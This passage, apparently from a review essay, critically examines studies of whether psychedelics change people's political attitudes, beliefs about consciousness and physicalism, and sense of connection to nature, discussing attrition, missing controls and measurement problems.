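The first came from an online study of 629 adults who planned to take a psychedelic on their own initiative. The researchers emailed them questionnaires timed around the planned date, and 269 people answered two weeks after the experience and 180 after four weeks. The second came from 28 healthy volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic. They received a token 1 milligram of psilocybin, and 25 milligrams four weeks later. The researchers told them only that each dose could be anything up to 25 milligrams. The third came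 from the 59 depressed patients in the escitalopram trial.

| Group | Score before | Scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lyons and Carhart-Harris: 7 patients, psilocybin | 2.89 | 2.43 at one week, 2.27 at 7–12 months |
| Lyons and Carhart-Harris: 7 healthy people, no treatment | 2.40 | 2.31 and 2.33 at the same dates |
| Simonsson and colleagues: people planning their own use | 1.87 | 1.79 at two weeks, 1.79 at four weeks |
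| Simonsson and colleagues: 28 healthy volunteers, 1 mg psilocybin | 2.11 | 2.22 at two weeks, 2.09 at four weeks |
| Simonsson and colleagues: the same volunteers, 25 mg psilocybin | 2.09 | 1.92 at two weeks, 1.96 at four weeks |
| Simonsson and colleagues: 30 depressed patients, psilocybin | 2.24 | 2.21 at six weeks |
| Simonsson and colleagues: 29 depressed patients, escitalopram | 2.18 | 2.12 at six weeks |

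The online group is the largest, but it is the least informative about how psychedelics affect first-time users, because 91 per cent of its members had taken one before. If psychedelics do make people less authoritarian, these members may already have changed. Most of the group also stopped responding. Average authoritarianism scores fell by 0.08, but the confidence intervals for change within the same people are centred on a fall of only about 0.04, so part of the apparent fall may have come from more authoritarian people dropping out.

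The healthy volunteers came closest to showing an effect. Their average was 0.17 lower two weeks after the 25-milligram dose than just before it. Simonsson and colleagues report a p-value of 0.352 for this fall after correcting for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.09, or about 0.04 on a one-tailed test like the one used in 2018. The 2018 analysis would have counted this result as significant, so the two studies differ more in how strict their tests were than in their data.

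The stricter test seems right here because the volunteers' scores also changed without an active dose. Between two and four weeks after the 1-milligram dose, their average fell by 0.13, the same drop as four weeks after the full dose. Every volunteer also received the doses in the same order, so the drug's effect is hard to separate from the passage of time.

Only the escitalopram trial randomly assigned patients to psilocybin or another treatment. Authoritarianism fell by 0.03 points with psilocybin and by 0.06 with escitalopram. Given the spread of the scores, psilocybin is unlikely to have lowered authoritarianism by more than about 0.2 points beyond any effect of escitalopram. The results are therefore compatible with a small effect but not with one as large as the 0.46-point fall of 2018, at least in patients like these.

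Simonsson and colleagues point out that their participants all started with lower scores than the seven patients, which may have caused a "floor effect", where scores are already too low to fall much further. This explanation fits the online group best. Its members already disagreed with the average statement, and to match the 2018 fall they would have had to strongly disagree with about three in five statements. It fits the depressed patients in the randomised trial less well, because they started more than a point above the bottom of the scale.

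Simonsson told Dolan (2026), in *New research challenges the idea that psychedelics reduce authoritarian attitudes*, that researchers had not designed these studies mainly to answer this question. They did not record what political news participants followed or the politics of the people looking after them. These omissions matter if a psychedelic's effect depends on the people around the person taking it.

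### The Fourth of July and the party conventions

A much larger study, by researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet and elsewhere, looked at that possibility by surveying US adults twice, two months apart. It measured support for partisan violence, meaning the view that it can be acceptable to harm political opponents. According to Healing Maps' *Can Psychedelics Shift Political Beliefs?*, 21,990 people answered the first survey and 12,345 the second, and 505 of those who answered both had used a psychedelic in between.

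The researchers then compared users by the date of their most intense experience. *Tripping during a political convention was linked to more support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that support for partisan violence fell among people whose experience was on the Fourth of July, compared with people who had used psychedelics on other dates. Exploratory analyses showed the opposite pattern for the party conventions. DB Recovery Resources' *Psychedelics shift political attitudes* specifies the 2024 conventions and adds that support was also higher among people who took the drugs close to Election Day.

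These results are weaker than the size of the survey suggests, because they depend on the respondents who had used a psychedelic, only about 4 per cent of those who answered twice. The Fourth of July and Election Day in 2024 were about four months apart, so 505 experiences spread evenly over that time would average about four a day. More people probably take psychedelics on a public holiday, but Healing Maps still describes the holiday group as small. It reports the direction of each change but not its size, so readers of its account can't tell whether the differences were large enough to matter. The convention result also came from an exploratory analysis. When researchers look at several dates without choosing one beforehand, some date is likely to stand out by chance.

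The dates of use were not assigned either, and someone who takes mushrooms with friends at a holiday barbecue may differ in many ways from someone who takes them alone during a convention. People's support for violence might also rise as an election approaches, whether or not they take anything. Separating that from the drug's effect would require a comparison with similar non-users who answered the surveys on the same dates. In this sample, the two groups probably were not similar. *Longitudinal associations of naturalistic psychedelic use with psychotic and manic symptoms* appears to draw on the same survey, since the numbers are identical. It reports that the groups differed in age, religiosity, political affiliation and other drug use, and that 82 per cent of the users had taken psychedelics before the study, compared with 21 per cent of the others.

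Support for partisan violence is hard to measure even in people who have not taken drugs. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2021), in *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence*, estimate that surveys exaggerate it by 30 to 900 per cent, depending on how the questions are worded. One reason is that one respondent may take "violence" to mean a scuffle at a rally, while another takes it to mean an assassination. Such errors matter more in small groups, where a few odd answers can shift the average.

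### Psychedelics as amplifiers

Many researchers now favor the view that psychedelics have no political direction of their own and strengthen whatever politics a person brings to the experience or meets around it. The MIND Foundation's 2021 essay *Psychedelics* calls the drugs "politically pluripotent", after the stem cells that can turn into many kinds of tissue. It distinguishes a person's own political outlook (the "political set") from the politics of the people and events around them (the "political setting").

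*Right-Wing Psychedelia* (Pace and Devenot, 2021) collects historical cases of people who stayed authoritarian after taking psychedelics, or who became radical after long experience with them. The MIND Foundation essay adds that a self-described psychedelic shaman and an LSD dealer were among the crowd that stormed the US Capitol in 2021, and that some neo-fascists have credited LSD with helping them accept Nazi ideas. These cases refute the claim that psychedelics always make people less authoritarian. They can't show the average effect, or establish that the drug radicalised anyone, since someone already moving to the far right may credit LSD afterwards.

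In a non-political experiment, Duerler and colleagues (2020) asked volunteers to rate works of art, showed them an average rating that supposedly came from 70 earlier participants, and asked them to rate the works again. Volunteers on LSD were more likely to move towards the group's rating, but only if it was already close to their own. If political opinions behave the same way, liberals in like-minded company would become more liberal and conservatives more conservative, while an extremist pamphlet would have little effect on a moderate. Patients whose therapists did not reveal their politics would not change, which would fit the results from the escitalopram trial.

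The amplifier view fits almost any result after the event, because researchers can attribute a move to the left, a move to the right or no move at all to the surroundings unless they record those surroundings beforehand. The view also claims both that psychedelics strengthen a person's own outlook and that they draw people towards those around them, and these claims can conflict. If a conservative takes LSD at a left-wing festival, she should become more conservative under the first claim and less conservative under the second. The art experiment suggests that her views would hardly change, because the crowd's opinions are too far from hers.

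The essay proposes a way to test the amplifier view. Researchers would record volunteers' politics, have them rate political statements on LSD, show them ratings from an invented group, and ask them to rate the statements again. The experiment would need a placebo comparison, because people drift towards a group's opinion even without a drug. If the volunteers on LSD moved no further than those on placebo, the result would count against the amplifier view.

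If the amplifier view is correct, a joint change in beliefs and values after psychedelic use would also be harder to interpret. A political movement tells its members both what is wrong with the country and what to care about. Someone who adopted more of its beliefs and values after a psychedelic may have changed both together because the movement teaches them together.

### What the five statements measure

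Even a large and reliable fall in scores on the authoritarianism questionnaire would not show whether beliefs or values had changed, because the questionnaire mixes statements of belief with statements of value.

The statement that young people don't have enough respect for traditional values is the closest to a factual belief. How much respect they have is a factual question that surveys could investigate, but "enough" adds a standard. A grandfather who agrees with the statement might stop agreeing after a summer with his grandchildren because he finds them more respectful than he had thought, even though his standard is the same. Or he might see them as he did before but decide that tradition deserves less respect than he used to demand, which would be a change in his values.

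The claim that people must obey the law even when it is wrong is a moral judgement, so a change in agreement with it is the best candidate for a change in values, particularly in someone who prizes obedience for its own sake. But people also defend the principle on practical grounds, because they think order would collapse if everyone chose which laws to follow. Someone who stopped believing that could drop the principle and still care about order as much as before. Philosophers also disagree about whether a moral judgement is itself a kind of belief, so even a clear change in this answer would not settle whether it was a change in beliefs or in values.

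The other three statements, on sentencing, schools and protest, are policy preferences, and these most obviously depend on beliefs. A shopkeeper who wants longer sentences because he thinks they prevent burglaries may change his answer if he learns that they don't, but he will still want his shop to be safe. If he wants burglars to suffer because they deserve it, the same evidence would not move him, and a change of answer would more probably mean that he cared less about punishment. A change on the protest statement might mean that someone values free assembly more, or only that they no longer expect marches to turn into riots.

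Averaging the five ratings hides all of these differences, so the published scores do not show which ratings changed. People's answers to the five statements are also only loosely related. Simonsson and colleagues report a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) between 0.62 and 0.70, on a measure that approaches 1 when people answer all the items consistently. Researchers could learn more by asking a factual question alongside each preference, such as whether longer sentences reduce crime. If people's support for longer sentences fell after psilocybin while their view of the facts stayed the same, that would be better evidence of a change in values than anything in these studies.

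Support for partisan violence has the same ambiguity. Whether violence is ever justified is a moral question, but people's answers depend on how dangerous they think the other party is. Someone who spent the Fourth of July with neighbours who vote the other way might become less willing to excuse violence because the neighbours seemed less threatening, without any change in how much she cares about her country or her opponents.

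## Beliefs about consciousness, reality and God

Political opinions mix views about the facts with views about what ought to happen. The claims that a tree is conscious and that God exists look like purer cases of belief, even if nobody can find out whether they are correct. Changes in such beliefs are therefore the most natural evidence for the half of premise 2 about beliefs.

Most of the studies measure movement towards or away from physicalism (also called materialism), the view that reality is wholly physical and the mind is something the brain does. Among non-physicalists, dualists think mind and matter are separate, idealists think everything derives from mind, and panpsychists think mind is a basic feature of all things, including rocks. Some studies report large shifts towards non-physicalist beliefs and others almost none. Much of the difference depends on whether researchers recorded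 people's beliefs before they took the drug or questioned them only afterwards.

### Before and after a ceremony

Timmermann and colleagues recruited people online who planned to take a classic psychedelic at a retreat, ceremony or other guided session, and 866 answered their questionnaire. Answers to nine of its thirteen statements were correlated, so the researchers combined them into a single score for non-physicalist beliefs. The statements that count most towards the score describe a separate realm that people can visit and a principle that unifies the universe and is beyond any scientific explanation.

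The score measures distance from physicalism, not commitment to any particular philosophy. Agreeing that mind and matter are separate realms raises it, and so does agreeing that the physical world is an illusion generated by the mind, although few philosophers would hold both views. Someone whose score goes up may just have become less sure that matter is all there is.

Scores had moved away from physicalism by an average of 0.33 standard deviations four weeks after the ceremony and 0.46 after six months. The standard deviation here measures how much the changes varied from person to person. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 63 per cent of people had moved away from physicalism at four weeks and the rest towards it. Among the 53 people who had never taken a psychedelic before, the average shift was 0.53 at four weeks and 0.73 at six months.

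Timmermann and colleagues also sorted people by the position they had favoured most strongly beforehand. Afterwards, more than half of the firm materialists had moved to dualism or to no clear preference, but 37 per cent of the firm dualists had also lost their clear preference. Some of this movement would happen without a drug, since extreme answers tend to soften when people are asked again. The panpsychism result is harder to explain this way, because people who had been neutral about it tended to become believers, whereas chance would have moved them in both directions.

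The study's main weakness is that few people stayed in it. The before-and-after tests use 122 people, about 14 per cent of the 866. A later paper from Johns Hopkins reports 386 replies at four weeks, so the 122 are probably those who answered on all three dates. People who felt sick at a retreat and went home unimpressed have little reason to answer a survey about it six months later. If they dropped out more often than people whose outlook had changed, the average shift among those who stayed would overstate the change in the whole group.

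The survey also had no comparison group. People who book an ayahuasca retreat may already be reading about spirits and doubting physicalism, and might have continued to do so without the retreat.

The researchers looked for factors associated with the change using path analysis, which fits several regressions together to estimate whether one factor works through another. On the day after the ceremony, participants had rated their "emotional synchrony", how far they felt the same emotions as the rest of the group. Those who reported more synchrony shifted further from physicalism, and the strength of this link depended on how readily they usually went along with their peers. Synchrony was higher in people who identified with the group just before the ceremony and in those who are easily absorbed in an experience. Younger people and women also tended to report more synchrony.

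The researchers had also expected vivid visions and mystical-type experiences to predict the shift, but neither did, and they dropped both from the model. This fits better with people picking up the outlook of their group than with people learning something from what they saw. The evidence is only suggestive, because the analysis was exploratory and nobody recorded what the organisers or the other guests believed. What people believed before the ceremony also strongly predicted what they believed four weeks later (a standardised coefficient of 0.75, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to the others).

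### The same beliefs in a randomised trial

Timmermann and colleagues then looked for the same shift in the depressed patients of the Imperial escitalopram trial. These patients answered a shortened questionnaire of five statements about other realms, magical ways of reaching them, dualism, physicalism and a principle beyond science. None was about panpsychism, so the trial can't confirm the survey's result on panpsychism.

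At six weeks, the psilocybin group had moved away from physicalism by 0.45 standard deviations. The escitalopram group had moved in the same direction by 0.2, which was not significant. The key comparison, between the two groups' changes, gave p = 0.041 on a one-tailed test and would have given about 0.08 on a two-tailed test. Timmermann and colleagues chose the one-tailed test because they already expected a particular direction from the survey results. That is a reasonable justification, but the difference between the groups is significant only if one accepts it.

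Among patients whose depression had at least halved, the shift was larger with psilocybin than with escitalopram (one-tailed p = 0.041), but the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference, −0.17 to 1.26, includes zero.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the patients given psilocybin were already drifting away from physicalism faster than the others. But it doesn't separate the drug's effects from the effects of what patients associate with it. Patients could probably tell which drug they had received (functional unblinding), and many people think of psilocybin as a spiritual drug and antidepressants as medical ones. The researchers also note that they did not record the views of the trial staff, who may have passed some of their outlook on to patients.

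### Remembering what one used to believe

The largest changes come from an online survey by researchers at Johns Hopkins, who invited people who attributed a change in their beliefs to a psychedelic. Each respondent chose the experience that had changed their beliefs most, which on average had happened about eight years earlier. In a single sitting, they then rated how far they had agreed with a list of statements a month before the experience and a month after it, and how far they agreed at the time of the survey.

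Nayak and Griffiths (2022), in *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, analysed the first 1,606 complete survey responses to study mind perception, meaning how far people attribute conscious experience to other things. The share who agreed that plants can have conscious experience rose from 26 per cent before the psychedelic experience to 61 per cent after. The share rose from 33 to 57 per cent for insects, from 8 to 26 per cent for natural objects such as rocks, and from 3 to 15 per cent for man-made objects such as chairs. Agreement that the universe is conscious rose from 34 to 80 per cent. Beliefs about free will, black cats and the Loch Ness monster hardly changed, so respondents were not simply agreeing more with everything.

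The full survey had 2,374 respondents, including most or all of these 1,606, so it is not independent confirmation. Respondents also reported increased belief in dualism and the paranormal, and the share who called themselves non-believers fell from 36 to 13 per cent.

*Navigating groundlessness* (Argyri, Evans and colleagues, 2025) cites another retrospective survey, by Davis and colleagues, in which half of the atheists who had taken DMT said they were no longer atheists afterwards. The survey covered only people who had met some kind of being after inhaling the drug, so it left out many atheists who took DMT and met none. According to *Computational spirits*, a review of these encounters, only 45 per cent of 3,778 DMT reports posted on Reddit mention one.

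Self-selection affects the Johns Hopkins survey even more directly. Nayak and Griffiths turned away 264 people because they had not had a belief-changing experience. The survey can therefore suggest which way beliefs tend to move when people feel that a psychedelic has changed them, but not how often people feel changed. It also does not capture every kind of change equally, because many people take "changes in your beliefs" to mean religious beliefs. Someone who had become a more convinced materialist might not have thought the invitation applied to them.

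Respondents' recall of their earlier beliefs is a further problem. Only 80 per cent agreed that they had been capable of conscious experience before the drug, while 97 per cent agreed that they were capable of it afterwards. Hardly anyone doubts that they are conscious, so the "before" answers can't all be accurate reports of what people used to think. Some respondents may have taken "conscious experience" to mean a special kind of awareness that the drug had shown them. Others may have lowered their "before" ratings on every question. Either would also exaggerate the increases for plants and rocks.

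The survey also provides little evidence about how long the changes lasted. Ratings for "now" were almost the same as those for "after", but respondents gave both in one sitting, years after the experience, and probably inferred one from the other.

People who scored higher on the Mystical Experience Questionnaire had larger increases in mind perception. Some of this association comes from overlap between the two questionnaires, because one item on the Mystical Experience Questionnaire is about awareness of "the life or living presence in all things". A person who rates this item highly has already reported part of the belief that the experience is supposed to have produced.

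### Asking before the mushrooms

Two years later, a Johns Hopkins group tested these findings by recruiting people before they took psilocybin outside a laboratory (Nayak, White and colleagues, 2024, *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*). The advertisements mentioned dose, mood and surroundings, but not beliefs. Only 2 to 4 per cent of participants took the drug in a ceremony.

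Participants rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The researchers added the mind perception items after the study began, so only 255 people answered them at every date, compared with 623 for the statements about reality.

| Statement | Before | 2–4 weeks after | 2–3 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some insects can have conscious experience | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
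| Some fungi can | 0.67 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Plants can | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Natural objects such as rocks can | −1.19 | −1.04 | −0.90 |
| The universe is conscious | 1.40 | 1.58 | 1.60 |
| Materialism: only the physical is real | −1.07 | −1.13 | −1.05 |
| Idealism: everything derives from mind | −0.39 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| Dualism: mind and matter are distinct | −0.56 | −0.49 | −0.67 |
| Determinism: everything had to happen as it did | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

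Mind perception rose for insects, fungi, plants, apes and four-legged animals at both follow-ups. The largest increase, for insects, was about a third of a standard deviation. Ratings for rocks and the universe were significantly higher only at the later follow-up. Participants' ratings of themselves and other people barely changed, because nearly everyone had already strongly agreed that humans have minds. This contrasts with the 80 per cent in the retrospective survey.

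Belief in materialism, idealism and dualism did not change significantly after people took psilocybin, but belief in determinism had risen slightly two to three months later. On average, psilocybin did not turn atheists into believers. Of 657 people, 24.4 per cent called themselves non-believers and 46.1 per cent believers before the drug, compared with 25.4 and 46.6 per cent two to three months later.

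In the full retrospective survey from Johns Hopkins, the average rating for insects, fungi, plants, and natural and man-made objects rose from −0.9 to 0.2. In the Johns Hopkins prospective study, the average for the same five items rose from −0.13 to 0.22. The final averages are almost identical, but the increase in the retrospective survey is about three times as large because its starting average was much lower. Nayak and colleagues give two possible reasons for the lower starting average. People may remember their former beliefs as further from their present ones than they were, or the earlier survey may have attracted people who did start out lower and had more room to change.

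In the prospective study, participants with higher mystical scores did not change more on any of the fifteen measures. The association in the retrospective survey may therefore be partly due to memory, since people who remember an overwhelming experience are also likely to remember being transformed by it.

The prospective study had no control group, so the rise in mind perception could come partly from answering the same questions three times and thinking about them in between. A growing tendency to agree with statements is a less likely explanation, because ratings of dualism and idealism did not rise. Attrition was severe here too. Of the 7,989 people who completed the first survey, 657 (about 8 per cent) completed the last, although some of the others may never have taken the mushrooms they had planned to take. If people who had changed were more likely to reply, attrition would have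 exaggerated the changes, which makes the lack of change in religious belief more convincing. But attrition could also have hidden some changes, if the people most shaken by the experience were too unsettled to reply.

The lack of change in materialism in Nayak's sample is still hard to reconcile with the ceremony survey. The mix of participants probably explains part of the difference. First-time users made up 43 per cent of the people in Timmermann and colleagues' before-and-after tests, but only 13 to 14 per cent of Nayak's sample were reporting on their first psychedelic experience (another count in the paper gives 172 newcomers, about a quarter of the sample). An exploratory analysis found that materialism fell by 0.27 standard deviations among Nayak's newcomers, a smaller shift than among first-timers at the ceremonies but in the same direction. People who have taken psychedelics many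 times may already have undergone most of the change.

The questions also differed. Timmermann and colleagues asked about realms that people can visit and about supernatural events, and these statements weigh heavily in their score. Nayak's four statements about reality cover neither topic, so a participant who became convinced during a psilocybin session that other worlds exist would have no obvious way to report it. If feeling in step with a group is what shifts people's beliefs, we would also expect a smaller shift in a study where hardly anyone attended a ceremony.

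Prospective studies suggest that people attribute consciousness somewhat more widely after taking psychedelics. The evidence that they move away from physicalism is weaker, and any such move seems more likely in first-time users and in ceremonies. *Psychedelics and Consciousness*, a 2021 review, warned that nobody knew how large these changes were or how many people had them. Newer data narrow the range of estimates for naturalistic psilocybin use, but the participants were mostly white, male and experienced with psychedelics.

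### When a worldview gives way

An average can stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions. For example, the proportion of atheists would stay at a quarter if ten atheists came to believe in God and ten believers became atheists. Interviews and written accounts can't show how often this happens, but they describe what it is like to go through such a change.

Argyri and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had struggled with questions of existence after a psychedelic trip. The interviewees came from a larger survey of 608 people with difficulties lasting more than a day, so all of them had found the change hard in some way. Eight had moved from atheism and materialism to a spiritual outlook. One of them had a very difficult experience with psilocybin and later took vows as a Buddhist nun. Four others had left traditional religion for something more mystical or magical. One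 of these had been thinking of becoming a rabbi but became a Wiccan priestess instead, partly because no higher power had come to help during the trip. Two had moved from spiritual searching to a more scientific and sceptical view, as a way out of the crisis.

The researchers use "ontological shock" for the disorientation that follows when an experience contradicts someone's basic picture of reality. Fifteen of the 26 participants had periods in which the world seemed unreal, and twelve could not stop trying to work out what the experience had meant. Eleven found it very hard to work or study, and five had felt hopeless or suicidal. The most common source of help, mentioned by twenty-two people, was practices that brought their attention back to the body and their surroundings, such as yoga, swimming or walking barefoot on grass. Some recovered by deciding that what they had seen was a fact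 about their own mind rather than the universe.

A few interviewees had taken cannabis or MDMA rather than a classic psychedelic. One of them, an atheist clerk in the US Air Force, became a medium after taking cannabis. His story is evidence that an intense altered state can precede a change of worldview, but not that activating the serotonin 2A receptor caused the change.

Argyri, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from boundlessness*, collected written accounts from 90 people who said that psychedelics had changed them significantly and for a long time. From a list of possible effects, 72 per cent ticked a shift in their worldview or their spiritual or religious beliefs. When they described in their own words how their understanding of reality had changed, 29 per cent wrote about nature seeming more alive, 9 per cent about moving away from a purely physical picture of the world,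 9 per cent about becoming more religious and 6 per cent about becoming less certain. The option on the list was broad, so the 72 per cent probably includes people whose beliefs changed in quite different ways.

Of these people, 64 per cent called their transformation positive, but 48 per cent had also gone through a period of doubting that their surroundings were real, and 36 per cent had felt paranoid. They had all answered an advertisement about lasting change, so these rates can't be used to estimate the risk for an ordinary user. The rates still support the suggestion by Timmermann and colleagues that researchers may have a duty to tell volunteers beforehand that their beliefs could change.

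The survey is one of the few in which the same people reported changes in both beliefs and values. When describing how they understood themselves, 23 per cent wrote about a shift in purpose and values. New purposes and values often appeared together with a sense that all things are one and that reality depends on one's point of view. This shows joint change only as participants described it afterwards, because nobody had recorded their beliefs or values beforehand. People who explain a transformation in writing will naturally connect its parts, and more than half of the participants said that their understanding of the experience had changed over time.

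### What kind of knowing changes

The argument against separability concerns knowledge as well as belief, but the beliefs in these studies are hard to verify. Competent people with the same evidence disagree about whether mind could exist without matter, and no experiment has settled whether a beetle feels anything. The questionnaires measure how strongly people agree with a position, not whether it is true or whether they have good reasons for it. A higher score for non-physicalist beliefs therefore doesn't show that people have gained or lost knowledge. Nayak and Griffiths likewise write that the persistence of these beliefs neither supports nor undermines their truth.

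A drug session can also make a belief feel like knowledge. *Psychedelics and Consciousness* describes how people commonly feel that what they perceive in the altered state is real, and often more real than ordinary life. A person who comes away certain that the universe is conscious will say that she knows it. A researcher could measure her certainty, but it isn't evidence that the universe is conscious.

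There is little reason to expect that psilocybin had changed people's everyday knowledge several weeks later, though none of these researchers checked. A gardener who comes home from a retreat believing that her roses are conscious presumably still knows when to prune them and which ones get blackfly. The smoker who knows the risks and does not care has this kind of knowledge, and a change in her views on dualism would not affect it.

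Knowing what other people value is another everyday kind of knowledge. The gardener may know her neighbour wants the hedge kept low, whether or not she cares about pleasing him. In the 2026 survey, 81 per cent of participants said their understanding of others had changed, and many described more empathy. Nobody tested whether they had become better at telling what another person wants. They may have learned something about other people, come to care more about them, or only felt closer to them.

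Some statements in this literature express values as well as beliefs. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics* summarises the core of a mystical-type experience as the thesis that a single reality lies behind the one we perceive and is in some sense conscious and sacred. The words "single" and "conscious" describe that reality, while "sacred" also expresses an attitude towards it, since people who call a grove sacred usually mean that nobody should cut it down. Someone who comes to accept the whole thesis after a session has changed a belief and perhaps a value at the same time.

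The mind perception items come closer to pure belief, because a person can think a beetle is conscious and step on it anyway. That belief could still give the person a reason to avoid stepping on it, but the surveys did not measure whether people who attributed more consciousness to insects and plants also cared more about them.

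## Feeling connected to nature

Someone who comes to believe that plants and insects are conscious might also come to care more about them. Studies of "nature relatedness", a person's sense of connection with the natural world, come closer to testing this than the surveys of mind perception do. Several research groups report that nature relatedness rises after psychedelics. The rise looks like a joint change in beliefs and values, since feeling connected to nature seems to involve both a view of one's place in the world and a concern for other living things, but much of that appearance comes from the questionnaire used to measure it.

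### The six statements

Elizabeth Nisbet and two colleagues published the Nature Relatedness Scale in 2009. People rate 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their score is the average rating. Eight statements are about identifying with nature ("self"), six about enjoying being outdoors ("experience"), and seven about the harm people do to the environment and other living things ("perspective"). *The Relationship Between Climate Change Issue Engagement, Connection to Nature* gives "I think a lot about the suffering of animals" as an example of a perspective statement.

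Nisbet and Zelenski (2013), in *The NR-6*, reduced the scale to six statements for studies with little time.

| Statement | Group | What agreement mainly expresses |
|---|---|---|
| "My ideal vacation spot would be a remote, wilderness area" | experience | a want |
| "I take notice of wildlife wherever I am" | experience | a habit of attention |
| "I always think about how my actions affect the environment" | self | a habit of thought, probably with concern behind it |
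| "My connection to nature and the environment is a part of my spirituality" | self | a belief, a devotion or both |
| "My relationship to nature is an important part of who I am" | self | a priority |
| "I feel very connected to all living things and the earth" | self | a feeling, perhaps based on a belief that all life is linked |

The holiday statement most plainly expresses a want, but a person can long for the wilderness without caring whether anyone protects it. Birdwatchers and hunters both notice wildlife. Someone who always thinks about how her actions affect the environment probably does so because she cares, though her job may also require it. The meaning of the spirituality statement depends on the person's spirituality, which for some people is a set of beliefs about spirits in nature and for others a practice of gratitude. The fifth statement comes closest to a value, since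 it is about importance. Agreement with the last could rise because a person has come to believe something about how living things depend on one another, or because she feels warmly towards them.

None of the six statements is a plain belief about the world. The closest one in the full scale, "I am not separate from nature, but a part of nature", is not in the short form. The short form also omits the whole perspective group, which contains the plainest statements of concern. Nisbet and Zelenski chose the six using answers from more than 1,200 earlier participants, partly by how well each statement correlated with scores on other questionnaires about environmental attitudes and well-being. They concluded that the perspective statements may measure environmental attitudes, which are related to feeling connected but distinct from it.

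In a sample of 184 students, scores on the short and full scales correlated at 0.90, so the short form ranks people in nearly the same order. This correlation reflects differences between people in ordinary life, where those who feel close to nature usually also worry about it. A drug might increase the feeling without the worry, and scores on the short form would not show this.

Averaging the six ratings makes the problem worse. Suppose a woman feels far more connected to all living things after a session and moves from 3 to 5 on that statement, but she wants the same beach holiday as before and thinks no more than before about what she throws away. Her average rises by a third of a point, and a researcher who takes the scale to measure both outlook and concern will report that both have changed. *The NR-6* describes nature relatedness as involving awareness and understanding of the natural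 world, which sounds like knowledge. *Psychedelic unselfing*, a paper on how psychedelic experiences change values, counts it under a value category that covers preserving the natural environment. The same rise could therefore be evidence of a changed belief in one paper and a changed value in another. Publishing the six ratings separately would partly solve this.

### Before and after a planned trip

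In *From Egoism to Ecoism*, Kettner, Gandy and colleagues (2019) used the six statements to survey people who were planning to take a psychedelic on their own initiative. They advertised on drug-related websites between March and November 2017, and 654 people answered a week before the planned date. Of these, 315 answered again two weeks after the experience, 212 after four weeks and 64 after about two years. Three-quarters of the original group were men, and only 62 people had never taken a psychedelic. The survey was also open to users of a few drugs, such as *Salvia divinorum*, that are not classic psychedelics.

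The average score was 4.01 before the experience, 4.13 two weeks after it and 4.12 after four weeks. Both increases were statistically significant (p = 0.027 and 0.024) but small. A rise of 0.12 is about 0.14 standard deviations, equivalent to seven people in ten moving up one step on one of the six statements. Scores had little room to rise, since participants began far above the Canadian student average of 3.00 to 3.34.

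Participants who had never taken a psychedelic averaged 3.52 at the start, and those who had taken one more than a hundred times averaged 4.45, a gap nearly eight times as large as the rise after a single experience. Small gains could add up over many trips, or people who love nature could be more likely to keep taking psychedelics. Kettner and colleagues note that even the newcomers scored slightly above the students, so people interested in psychedelics may already be more interested in nature before they first take one.

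The paper nevertheless describes the rise as evidence that psychedelics make people feel closer to nature. That claim is too strong because the survey had no comparison group. People who signed up in spring might have felt closer to nature when they answered again in early summer, even if they had taken nothing. Dropout may also have exaggerated the rise. The paper gives two averages for the four-week follow-up, 4.12 in the main analysis and 4.28 in the one that adds the two-year answers. It does not explain the difference, which is larger than the four-week rise.

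At two years the average was 4.38, and 47 of the 64 people who replied had taken a psychedelic again. Kettner and colleagues suggest that people who felt closer to nature may have sought it out more, which would have strengthened the feeling further, but they did not measure time spent outdoors. They also point out that people feel closer to nature as they age, and that those who had changed most may have been the most likely to reply.

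### Losing the self among trees

Kettner and colleagues expected nature relatedness to rise most in people who had experienced ego dissolution, since people who lose the sense of a boundary between themselves and their surroundings might go on feeling part of them. Across the whole sample, participants who rated their ego dissolution higher the day after the experience tended to have a larger rise in nature relatedness (p = 0.014). When the researchers added the score for mystical-type experience to the model, neither score significantly predicted the rise. The two scores correlated at more than 0.8, so we can't tell from these data which of them mattered.

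The surroundings seemed to matter mainly for people whose sense of connection to nature was at or below average at the start. Among those in this group who had access to nature during the trip, the increase in connection at two weeks correlated at 0.36 with how much they thought nature had influenced the experience, and at 0.20 with ego dissolution. Taken separately, these factors account for about 13 and 4 per cent of the variation in the increase. Both fell just short of significance when the researchers put all the predictors into one model for this group.

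The rating of nature's influence also depends on how a person responds to the surroundings, so it doesn't measure the surroundings themselves. Two friends might take mushrooms in the same wood, and one might say afterwards that the trees strongly influenced her experience while the other hardly noticed them. If the first friend's score for feeling connected to nature then rises more, the wood can't explain the difference. She may have been readier to find nature moving. Kettner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify where people had been.

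Natural surroundings are probably not necessary for the effect, if it is real. The seven depressed patients whose scores rose in the study by Lyons and Carhart-Harris took psilocybin in a clinical room with flowers in it. Kettner and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of eight placebo-controlled studies of psilocybin in healthy volunteers, some of whom spent the session in a brain scanner. Between 8 and 16 months later, 38 per cent reported a lasting positive change in their relationship to the environment, though this is their own retrospective estimate.

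An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to psilocybin or placebo and, separately, to a natural or an indoor setting. UCSF's *Investigating the Interaction of Psilocybin and Context of Its Administration* describes a trial with this structure, in which 120 healthy volunteers receive psilocybin or placebo in one of two contexts.

### Trials with a placebo

There is little placebo-controlled evidence on nature relatedness. *Effects of DMT on mental health outcomes in healthy volunteers* compared scores a week after DMT with scores a week after placebo and found no significant difference. The estimated effect was moderate (d = 0.44), so the trial doesn't rule out a real effect. In a second sample without a placebo, nature relatedness was higher two weeks after DMT than before it, but the increase was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

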